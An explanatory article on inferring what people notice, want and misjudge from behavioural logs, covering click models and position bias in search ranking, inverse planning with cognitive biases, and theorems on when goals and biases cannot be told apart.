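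These methods usually output a single number for each factor, with no measure of its uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead trained a neural network to produce a probability distribution for each factor. They acknowledge that shrinking every distribution to a single point can maximise their training objective, so the widths are only a rough guide to uncertainty. The model also treats the two factors as independent, so it cannot represent the main uncertainty in the example, which is that a higher examination rate for position 2 would imply a lower relevance for B.

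Once researchers know the examination rates, they can correct the clicks by *inverse propensity scoring*, which divides each click by the examination rate of its position. If people examine position 2 half as often as position 1, a click at position 2 counts twice as much as one at position 1. B's 200 clicks then count as 400, equal to A's 400 clicks in 1,000 showings, so the corrected clicks give no reason to rank A higher.

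The correction becomes unstable far down the list. If people examine a position only 2 percent as often as the first, one accidental click there counts as 50 clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, treated any examination rate below 10 percent as 10 percent, so no click could count as more than ten. This makes the estimates steadier but leaves some of the position bias in place.

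### How many swaps are enough

A search engine doesn't need to show every item in every position to infer the items' relative relevance from clicks. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves an exact condition using a network in which each position is a dot, and two dots are joined if at least one item has appeared in both positions for the same search. If the examination hypothesis holds, unlimited clicks determine the relative relevance of all items if and only if every dot is connected to every other, directly or through other dots.

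Suppose items move among positions 1 to 5 and among positions 6 to 10, but never between the groups. Halving the examination rates in the lower group and doubling the relevance of its items would leave every click rate unchanged. We could therefore use the log to rank items within each group, but not to tell whether an item from the lower group should rank above one from the upper group. Moving a single item between the groups and collecting enough clicks on it would make that comparison possible. A log with K separate groups needs K − 1 such moves.

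Chen and colleagues tested the condition on simulated clicks with two unconnected groups of positions. Three standard methods predicted the click rates almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below one in a hundred million, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83. One additional swap raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1.00. Collecting more clicks without the swap did not solve the problem.

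An assumption can sometimes replace the missing swap. When Chen and colleagues assumed that two neighbouring positions from different groups had the same examination rate, the correlation was 0.975 and the items were ranked in the right order. The approach worked less well when the two positions were further apart, because people do not examine distant positions equally often.

Old logs often contain swaps, because companies test different versions of their ranking on different users. But these accidental swaps do not always connect every condition in a model. Chen and colleagues modelled TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, and let examination depend on the type of result as well as its position. This gave them 20,704 separate conditions, which fell into 2,900 unconnected groups.

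### Two-tower models and the existing ranking

Many companies now use *two-tower models*, which have one neural network for relevance and another for examination. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, cite examples from YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex. The relevance tower gives each item a score γ from its content, and the bias tower gives each position k a score θₖ. The common version adds the scores and converts the sum into a probability:

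P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θₖ + γ)])

After training, the company discards the bias tower and ranks items by γ alone.

Adding position and item scores, instead of multiplying probabilities as the examination hypothesis does, leaves the same ambiguity. For A and B, click rates of 40 and 20 percent correspond to total scores of −0.41 and −1.39. The difference of 0.98 could come from the positions, the items or both. If the model learns a separate score for every item, Chen and colleagues' condition that swaps must connect the positions applies again.

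Hager and colleagues proved that the model also works without swaps if it predicts relevance from features of the items, such as how well their words match the search. Two nearly identical pages in different positions can then serve the same purpose as one page that moved. The features must overlap enough to connect all the positions, and the relevance score must change smoothly, so that similar pages get similar scores. The second condition is also a psychological assumption, since it implies that people want two pages about equally if their recorded features are alike.

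In simulations with a million search sessions, models that used features recovered the correct position effects even though the ranking never varied. A model with a separate score for each item could do so only if some items swapped positions. Outside such idealised conditions, there can be few pages with matching features at different positions, because pages that match on a few features often differ on others when many are recorded.

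In several experiments, two-tower models ranked items less well when the clicks came from a better existing ranking. Zhang and Bendersky (2023), in *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank*, argued that a good ranking confounds the two towers because it places relevant items in the positions people examine most. Hager and colleagues found this explanation incomplete. They proved that the existing ranking does not bias the estimates if the model can reproduce the true click probabilities and its parameters are identifiable.

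The existing ranking matters when the model is wrong. Training then reduces some prediction errors at the expense of others, and combinations of item and position that appear often get more weight. Suppose a ranking contains one fresh page and one stale page, and people always look at both. They click on the fresh page 40 percent of the time and the stale page 20 percent of the time. The existing ranking puts the fresh page first 90 percent of the time, but the new model doesn't include freshness. The click rate is 38 percent in position 1 and 22 percent in position 2, so the model wrongly estimates that people look less at position 2. If the order had been random, both rates would have been 30 percent and the estimated position effect would have been zero.

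In one simulation, Hager and colleagues gave the existing ranking 136 features and the new model only 100 of them. The estimated position effects were wrong, and the errors grew as the ranking became less random. A ranking that put the worst items first caused errors just as large, so the errors came from consistently sorting items by information the model did not have, rather than from the quality of the ranking.

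Weighting each item inversely to how often it appears in a position reduced this distortion, provided the ranking varied at least a little, but did not remove the errors the model made even with random rankings. Part of the decline also came from how researchers had simulated good rankings. They had sorted items by experts' ratings, which the model's features could not fully predict. When Hager and colleagues used a ranking trained on those features instead, the decline was much smaller.

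### Checking examination with an eye tracker

A swap separates the effect of an item from the effect of its position, but it doesn't show that the position effect comes from looking. That requires a separate measurement, which researchers had before most of these models existed. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions. They counted a result as viewed if the student's gaze rested on it for at least roughly a fifth of a second. The first phase produced usable recordings from 29 people.

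The recordings supported the general idea of position bias. Students tended to read from top to bottom, and they looked at the first two results much more than the others. Attention fell again after the sixth result or so, where most students had to scroll. Students who clicked on the third result had usually looked at the second (83 percent) and the first (74 percent) beforehand.

However, students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. To find out why, Joachims and colleagues secretly changed the order of the results for some people in a second phase, which had 16 usable recordings. Other people judged how relevant each result looked. The figures below cover searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results:

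| Order shown | Clicked on the first when it was more relevant | Clicked on the second when it was more relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

If students had looked at both results and judged them only by relevance, they should have chosen the better one about equally often in either position. Joachims and colleagues concluded that people trusted Google to put the best result first. The numbers are small, but the imbalance appeared in both conditions.

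This *trust bias* contradicts the assumption that position affects only whether people look. Suppose two items are swapped, and in either order people click the first 40 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. Half of them may never look at position 2, or all of them may look at both and trust the second item less. The clicks are the same in either case, so a click model would estimate that people looked at position 2 half as often as position 1, even if everyone had looked at both.

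A search company can sometimes rank results correctly without knowing whether position affects clicks through attention or trust. If every item in position 2 gets half the clicks it otherwise would, doubling those clicks gives the right ranking whatever the cause. But if trust also leads people to click on poor results at the top, position 1 gets some clicks that have nothing to do with relevance, and dividing by an examination rate won't remove them. Later models therefore include both a number of clicks that each position adds and a factor by which it multiplies them.

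The examination hypothesis also ignores how people compare items. When Joachims and colleagues showed Google's results in reverse order, students clicked results that the judges ranked lower. Among clicks in the top five positions, the average judged rank was 3.27, compared with 2.67 for the other orders. People may ignore an item on a page of good results but click it on a page of poor ones, even though the model gives it the same relevance on both.

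For these reasons, Joachims and colleagues proposed using clicks only to compare results. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably looked at both and preferred the third. In the first phase, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 81 percent of the time. Chance was 50 percent, and two judges agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. The inferences were about as accurate when the results were in reverse order.

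### What happened on Baidu

For years, researchers tested corrections for position bias mainly on simulated clicks, often generated by the same kind of model that the correction assumed. In 2022, the Chinese search engine Baidu released more than 1.2 billion real search sessions, along with experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 searches. In the first tests on these data, four standard corrections performed hardly better than raw clicks.

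The 2024 study by Hager and colleagues repeated the comparison more carefully, using about 1.8 million sessions for training. Position bias was clearly present, and four ways of estimating it gave broadly similar results. Three of the four relied on the same page appearing in different positions. Models that corrected for the bias also predicted clicks better. In one comparison, a two-tower model reduced average prediction error (log loss) from 0.221 to 0.213.

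These improvements barely affected the ranking. The scores below are higher when pages that experts rated highly appear near the top of the first ten results, and all the models used the same language-model features:

| What the model learned to predict | Raw clicks | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| The whole list together | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| The order of pairs | 8.23 | 8.22 |

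A random order scored 6.69. BM25, a 1990s formula that matches the words in the search with those in the page, scored 9.54 without using clicks. Changing the training method made much more difference than correcting for position. For whole language models trained on the clicks, one correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but another lowered it to 6.30.

Kleinberg and colleagues counted correcting position bias as a success for psychology in machine learning. On Baidu, the model found a position effect and successfully predicted clicks, but it didn't reliably bring the ranking closer to the experts' ratings.

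Hager and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The models were trained on the top ten results, but the experts also rated pages from much further down the list, and only about 13 percent of the rated searches appeared in the training data. The experts may also have valued different pages from the people who searched. Because their ratings don't record what searchers wanted, a low score does not prove that the estimates of relevance were wrong.

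Hager and colleagues think a lack of swaps is an unlikely explanation, because their four estimates of position bias agreed. That agreement is only partly reassuring, since all four methods assume the position-based model. The swaps in Baidu's log were also probably not random. If Baidu moved a page up when it became more useful, the extra clicks would look like an effect of position. The results come from one search engine and may not apply elsewhere.

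More realistic assumptions about behaviour may help. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) treats position effects as a sensible response to a ranking that is usually informative. In its model, a person inspects results one at a time, learns how good the page is, and stops when the best result so far stands out enough or the rest no longer seem worth the effort. A mediocre result can therefore keep someone searching longer than either an excellent or a terrible one. Ma trained a ranking model on how far down the page Baidu's users looked, and it agreed with experts' ratings better than comparable models trained on clicks did.

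Ma's model also shows how quickly inference gets harder when the hidden state is richer. A person who stops after one result may have trusted the ranking from the start, found something excellent, or given up in disappointment. How far they looked cannot distinguish these states, however many sessions the log contains. A record of later purchases would help, because it would show whether the person took one of the results.

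### Why examination is easier to infer than a bias

Click models assume very little about psychology beyond the idea that people look at a result before clicking it and look at some positions more than others. With ten positions, the model has only nine relative examination rates to estimate, and every search on the site provides evidence about them. Confusion and overreliance on early information lack this simple structure because they can affect many actions in different ways.

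Letting examination depend on even slightly more than position can make it unidentifiable. Chen and colleagues found no problem in two standard ranking datasets when examination depended on position alone. When they added simulated types of context, as few as 20 types in one dataset and 200 in the other broke the connections between conditions needed to identify it. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that existing methods mostly correct for position and cannot measure how much bias remains.

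Randomising search results is also unusually easy. Swapping two links is quick and usually does the searcher little harm, although putting a poor result first makes the page worse. Experiments can also expose some biases in learning, but they require control over the feedback people receive, and controlling feedback in someone's job is harder than reordering links. Sinha and colleagues had no control over the feedback received by the marketing analysts they studied.

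Joachims and colleagues used an eye tracker to compare where people clicked with where they looked, and found that trust explained part of what a click model would have attributed to attention. No equivalent instrument directly records whether an analyst relies too much on her first few visits.

Even for examination, the inference works much better for groups than for individuals. Suppose everyone examines position 1, half of them examine position 2, and swapping the positions of A and B has shown that the two are equally relevant, with people clicking on each 40 percent of the time when they examine it. If a particular person did not click on B in position 2, the chance that they examined it is only 37.5 percent (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8). More searches by other people would make that figure more precise, but they would not show whether this person saw B.

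## Inferring goals and biases together

Click models explain each click by what a person noticed and wanted at that moment. But many actions make sense only as steps towards something later, as when an analyst filters a table in order to export it. Researchers who use *inverse planning* assume a process by which people turn goals and beliefs into actions. They work out what a person with each possible set of goals and beliefs would do, then use Bayes' rule to find the sets that best fit the recorded actions. A closely related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward function, a set of numbers that represent how much the person values each action in each situation.

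Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that predicts actions from goals and beliefs a forward model, and one that infers goals and beliefs from actions an inverse model. Without labels, the inference relies on the forward model, so an error in that model can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes people know the opening hours may infer that this person wanted a walk. Similarly, a model that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps resetting a password enjoys doing so.

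### The Boltzmann rule

Most researchers allow for mistakes with the Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The researcher divides each result by the sum for all available actions to get probabilities. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

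Suppose a documentary is worth 3 to a viewer and a comedy is worth 2. If β is 1, the viewer picks the documentary with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or 0.73. If β is 2, the probability is 0.88.

The same rule can be used to infer a viewer's preferences from their choices. A video service knows that β is 1 and that one of the two films is worth 3 and the other 2, but has no idea which. If the viewer picks the documentary once, the probability that they prefer it is 0.73. If they pick it three times in a row, the probability rises to 0.95.

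The service had to know β because, with two options, the choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. No amount of data about those choices can separate the two numbers. A viewer who picks the documentary 73 percent of the time may have a mild preference and choose fairly carefully (a difference of 1 and a β of 1), or have a strong preference and choose carelessly (a difference of 4 and a β of 0.25). The product is also 1 if the comedy is worth 1 more and β is −1, which would mean the viewer tends to pick what they like less. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which they cannot confirm from a log of choices.

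The rule also treats every mistake as random. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out that someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. Random mistakes would not produce daily smoking, so the rule implies that this person prefers to smoke.

### Temptation and false beliefs as parameters

Evans and colleagues kept the Boltzmann rule but added biases to the process that assigns the values. One is hyperbolic discounting, a way of modelling temptation in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more gradually after that:

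present value = value / (1 + k × delay)

The parameter k sets how impatient the person is, and a k of 0 means that delay makes no difference.

For example, let k be 1 and let Alice value donuts at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 14. The direct route to the café takes five minutes and passes a donut shop after three. At the start, the donuts have a present value of 6/4, or 1.5, and the meal has a present value of 14/6, or about 2.3, so Alice sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 6 and the meal, still two minutes away, is worth 14/3, or about 4.7, so she goes in and eats donuts.

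Beth has the same preferences but can predict her own behaviour. She knows that if she takes the direct route she will stop for donuts, which have a present value of 1.5. A seven-minute route avoids the donut shop and gives the café a present value of 14/8, or 1.75, so she takes the longer route. Evans and colleagues call people like Alice naive and people like Beth sophisticated.

A model without discounting would probably infer that Alice prefers donuts and that Beth's detour was random. Evans and colleagues' model covers every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, self-knowledge and random error on a grid of possible values. In one test, an invented person ate donuts on two outings and reached the café on a third, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, but without discounting it inferred a preference for donuts.

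False beliefs are also parameters, and they make the inference less certain. If the long route passes a closed noodle shop, Beth may have preferred noodles, believed the shop was open, and settled for the café when she found it wasn't. This explains her route about as naturally as a fear of temptation does.

The model interpreted the actions of invented people only, and real people took part only as judges. Of the 50 who saw the three outings, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café, with a stated margin of error of 7 points, so the result does not rule out an even split. Other volunteers wrote their own explanations for a single outing, and their three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the model's. This is evidence that the model's inferences somewhat resemble an onlooker's, but much weaker evidence that it could find out what a real person wants, since onlookers can be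 wrong too.

Steinhardt and Evans show how much the discounting parameter can matter. In their simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person does the work, this model treats the whole sequence as random error, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

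### Limits on planning, memory and attention

People also make mistakes because working out the best action takes effort. The Boltzmann rule ignores this, since an action's probability depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. A person may take the best route through a simple maze and miss an equally short one through a complicated maze, but the rule gives both routes the same probability.

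Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replaced β with a hidden budget, the amount of searching a person does before acting:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goals, budget)

The sum covers all possible budgets. A search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower depth, so a single run supplies all the terms, which is faster than planning from scratch for each budget.

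Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method was used to infer these depths and how much each agent valued each exit. It recovered the depths almost perfectly, while a Boltzmann model showed no significant differences between the agents. It also predicted 44 percent of the next moves, compared with 20 percent for the Boltzmann model. They suggest that the remaining errors came from mistakes about the value of the exits. If so, the method was better at inferring how far ahead the agents looked than what their goals were, though the agents also chose partly at random. That randomness limits how well any model could predict their moves.

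The other two tests used real people. In one, a colour game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker uses the ordinary name, whereas a more strategic one may call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is more purple. The method inferred from 46,994 rounds that the least successful pairs were purely literal and that more successful pairs mixed the two approaches. It identified the target colour 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for a version with a Boltzmann parameter, so the predictions give almost no reason to model a budget rather than random error.

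The chess results are more persuasive. The inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The time limit is a useful check because people with more time can think further ahead, and the researchers did not build this into the method. But the gain in accuracy was again small. The method predicted 44.2 percent of moves correctly, against 43.8 percent for the best earlier approach. The researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win and that people search roughly as a chess program does.

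Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated forgetting in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T contains the reward. At each step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 22 percent chance (0.6³) of surviving three steps, but with three separate sightings of that age, the chance that at least one survives is 52 percent. Agents with this θ learned to look several times before leaving. Agents with a θ of 0.7 went back to check, and agents with no memory guessed without looking.

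The inference method keeps many candidate values of θ and, for each one, simulates many versions of what the agent might still remember. After every action, it gives more weight to the candidates that made the action likely. Midway through one run, it could not yet distinguish θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6, because both led to similar actions. By 100 steps, the average error across all runs was below 0.01.

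This accuracy depended on unusually favourable conditions. The method was given the maze, the agent's goal, what the agent had seen at every step and the form its forgetting took. It only had to choose from 11 candidate values that included the correct one. On a website, someone who returns to a page may have forgotten it or may be checking it carefully, and the researcher seldom even knows what the person was trying to do.

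Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, inferred what simulated drivers tended to overlook. Each driver plans as though only the objects they notice exist. Whether they notice an object depends partly on how useful it is for planning and partly on their bias towards or against that type of object. From 125 trips per driver, the method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well but did worse on parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, so they had a strong reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias. A bias could be hard to infer from a log of important decisions for the same reason, even if it affects the person whenever less is at stake.

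Banerjee and colleagues also recovered biases from about 12 minutes of simulated driving per driver in scenes taken from real roads. In both tests, they assumed they knew what the drivers wanted.

| Work | Inferred limitation | The goal | Whose actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Temptation, false beliefs | Inferred | Invented people |
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Depth of search | Inferred | Simulated agents |
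| Jacob and colleagues, colours | Strategic use of words | Recorded by the game | Real people |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Amount of search | Assumed to be winning | Real people |
| Zhu and colleagues | Forgetting | Known | Simulated agents |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Biased attention | Known | Simulated drivers |

The researchers inferred unknown goals and limitations together only for simulated agents whose decision-making they had programmed. Whenever the actions came from real people, the researchers either had a record of the goal or assumed one.

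### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no algorithm can infer both the goals and the biases of real people from behaviour alone. They divide the source of behaviour into two hidden parts, a reward function that represents the person's goals and a *planner* that turns those goals into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a lack of data cannot be the problem, but the observer still sees only the behaviour that the two parts produce together.

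Lena, an invented viewer, watches a comedy every evening from Monday to Saturday and a documentary every Sunday. Each of these explanations fits her behaviour exactly:

| How Lena plans | What Lena wants |
|---|---|
| She picks what she wants most | Comedies from Monday to Saturday, documentaries on Sunday |
| She picks what she wants least | Anything but what she watches |
| She follows a schedule, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
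| She gives in to easy films when she is tired from work | Documentaries every day |

A friend of Lena's might offer the last explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that versions of the other three exist for any behaviour. To make a person look perfectly rational, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If the observer reverses the sign of every reward and assumes that the person picks the lowest, the predicted actions stay the same. An indifferent planner ignores the rewards and has the behaviour built into it.

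Observing Lena in new situations would not help. The observer could build the same three explanations for her behaviour there too.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the goals. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Lena's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any planner and goals that explain her behaviour also reproduce it when run together, so their description cannot be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The perfectly rational explanation needs only those 1,000 bits and a short instruction to reward whatever the program does. It and its perverse and indifferent counterparts are therefore all close to the simplest explanation possible.

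The friend's explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which evenings were lapses and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture. They note that a full account of anchoring would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so a description of Lena's behaviour is unlikely to already contain those judgements.

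The conjecture matters because a small difference in length can greatly change an explanation's probability. In the usual mathematical version of this preference for simplicity, every extra bit halves that probability. If the friend's explanation were ten bits shorter than a rival, it would start out about 1,000 times more probable, so simplicity would favour the sensible answer.

Opposite goals are a problem even without the conjecture. The observer can take the friend's explanation, reverse all of Lena's goals and assume that her planner pursues the opposite of each goal. This adds only two minus signs to the description. In some programming languages it might add nothing, because "choose the lowest" could be the basic instruction and "choose the highest" the longer one. Whether the observer concludes that Lena loves or hates documentaries would then depend on the choice of language.

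An assistant that acted on the wrong explanation could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm as regret, the value a person loses because the assistant did not do what was best for them. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some goals that fit the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

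People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that an algorithm needs them too. One example is that people seldom want the exact opposite of everything they pursue. Few would dispute this assumption, but it only rules out the perverse explanation. Deciding whether Lena's comedies are a lapse requires a more debatable assumption about whether her tired or rested choices matter more, so we again face the problem of choosing a norm.

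Researchers can add assumptions by using biases that psychologists have already measured, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation. Ho and Griffiths describe a dataset of human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. A neural network trained on it predicted the choices better than any existing theory, and a mixture of classic theories did equally well with much less data. Such experiments come close to isolating the planner because the researchers know what each gamble pays. They still have to assume that participants want money, and a model trained on gambles may not apply to web searches.

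Another approach is to observe one person in several tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, even if the goals differ. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not a planner that always pursues the opposite of its goals, so they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the researcher knows the goal in some of the tasks.

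The Boltzmann rule shows why known goals help. Suppose an analyst does a practice task in which one option earns one point more than the other, and she picks it 73 percent of the time. If she values only the points, her β is 1. In her real work, she picks report A over report B 88 percent of the time, so A is worth 2 points more to her than B. This inference holds only if her β is the same in both tasks. If she takes more care over real work and her β there is 2, the difference is 1 point.

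Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner and tested it on simulated people in small navigation tasks. The simulated people were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less precisely than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when the researchers supplied some of the goals. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, the approach would need to combine data with known human biases. More accurate networks would reduce the imprecision, but the approach would still need the assumptions.

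### When the assumed psychology is wrong

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the psychology changes the inferred goals. Sometimes the wrong model fits badly enough for the researcher to notice. Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers who tended to overlook ice, then gave their trips to a standard method that assumes drivers notice everything. Under that assumption, the trips made sense only if the drivers liked ice. Even after the researchers adjusted the model's randomness, patience and reward for ice, the drivers it produced were more erratic than the originals and sometimes failed to reach their destination.

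A model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the person's goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the person plans could easily do worse, in which case choosing the model with the best predictions would select the wrong goal.

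Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as the exact moment someone pauses a video. Even if the assumed model is almost exactly right about how people behave in every situation, the error in the inferred goals, measured by squared distance, can be more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the precise actions in the dataset, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a real person.

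Under a further condition, the error in the goals shrinks along with the error in the model:

average squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The model's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c reflects how sharply the probability of an action changes with the person's goals. If very different goals lead to almost the same actions, as they do for the first 99 days of the boring task, c is close to zero and the formula allows a large error in the inferred goals.

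The condition also rules out an action becoming less likely as a goal gets stronger and then more likely again. Temptation can produce this pattern. If Beth valued the café at less than 12, she would take the direct route and eat donuts. Between 12 and 18, she would take the long route to avoid the shop. Above 18, she would take the direct route again, because she would want the café enough to walk past the donuts. So if she takes the direct route, we can't tell whether she cares very little about the café or a great deal.

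Hong and colleagues acknowledge simple exceptions. In their experiments, with several simulated biases and with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred goals. This result is encouraging for researchers whose model is already roughly correct, but it does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the goals if the model were right.

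### What mistakes can reveal

A bias can make goals easier to infer if the researcher knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021), with two rewards of different sizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot tell which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from this person than from the rational one. However, the researchers also found that wrongly treating a biased person as merely noisy harmed the inference more than the bias itself did.

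People who are still learning what they like also make informative mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who tries several genres of film before finding that they enjoy thrillers most. Most earlier methods would assume that the person chose films in the same way throughout.

They first study a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify this learner's favourite well enough by assuming it is the option they chose last. In general, the observer can't learn anything more about the learner's preferences. For example, someone who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre or enjoy all genres equally, and the log would be the same.

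The second kind of learner gradually learns the true values but keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule, so less valued options still appear in the log and an observer can infer the full ranking. If this person eventually watches thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent, and β is 1, thrillers are worth ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, more than documentaries.

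The early experiments distort these shares, but their influence fades if the person learns quickly enough. For example, if the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the average error after 100 choices is ten times what it is after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these results but did not test them on human data. They also assume that β is known and constant. They concede that the model is unrealistic in one respect, since a person would need to know the values perfectly to make errors in exactly the proportions the Boltzmann rule requires.

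Many logs are also far too short for the early choices to become negligible. The marketing analysts whose biases Sinha and colleagues assessed made at most 82 visits each. If an analyst spent the first 20 trying out different reports, those visits would make up at least 24 percent of her record, and a model that did not account for learning could wrongly attribute them to her preferences.

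## When biased and unbiased users leave identical logs

People who try things out have to judge how well each one worked, and they can get this wrong. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that even a long log may not expose someone who regularly mistakes failures for successes. A person who misperceives outcomes at fixed rates acts exactly as an unbiased person would in a different environment, so an observer who sees only the actions can do no better than guess which of the two produced them.

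Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerned goals and planning. In this theorem, both people want the same thing and choose the same way, so the ambiguity is between how a person perceives the world and how the world is.

### Learning by trial and error

The theorem uses a standard model of learning called a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a person repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the person does not know, and each try gives information only about the option chosen. The person therefore has to balance using what has worked so far against trying options that might be better.

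*Thompson sampling* is one way to strike this balance. The person keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one rate at random from each range, and chooses the option with the highest draw. An option that has often worked is usually chosen, but one that the person has hardly tried has a wide range and sometimes gets the highest draw. After seeing the outcome, the person updates that option's range by Bayes' rule.

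For example, Ana repairs household appliances using instructions from two websites, A and B. At first she thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each site, so she picks each with probability 1/2. If A's instructions seem to work, her estimate of A's success rate rises to 2/3, which is also the probability that she picks A next time. If they seem to fail, both numbers fall to 1/3.

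### Two people with the same log

For the kind of appliance Ana repairs, site A's instructions work half the time and site B's a quarter of the time. Ana recognises every success but mistakes one failure in five for a success, so A seems to her to work 60 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) and B 40 percent (0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75). Ben perceives every outcome correctly, but he repairs a different kind of appliance, for which A's instructions do work 60 percent of the time and B's 40 percent.

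| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True success rates of A and B | 50% and 25% | 60% and 40% |
| Perceived success rates of A and B | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% |
| Chance of choosing A for both of the first two repairs | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Chance of choosing B for both of the first two repairs | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Chance of returning to A after a first repair with A fails | 40% | 33% |

An observer who knows only which site each person visits cannot see the last row, because the log does not record which repairs failed.

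The general formula is:

perceived success rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

Here u is the share of successes that the person recognises, and v is the share of failures that the person mistakes for successes. For Ana, u is 1 and v is 0.2.

The proof follows each person's private record, which contains every choice and how it seemed to turn out. Both records are empty before the first repair. Whenever Ana and Ben have the same record, they hold the same beliefs and choose each site with the same probability. Whichever site they choose, the repair then seems to work with the same probability for both. Every possible record is therefore as likely for Ana as for Ben after one repair and, by the same reasoning, after any number of repairs. The observer's log is this record without the perceived outcomes, so every possible log is also as likely for Ana as for Ben.

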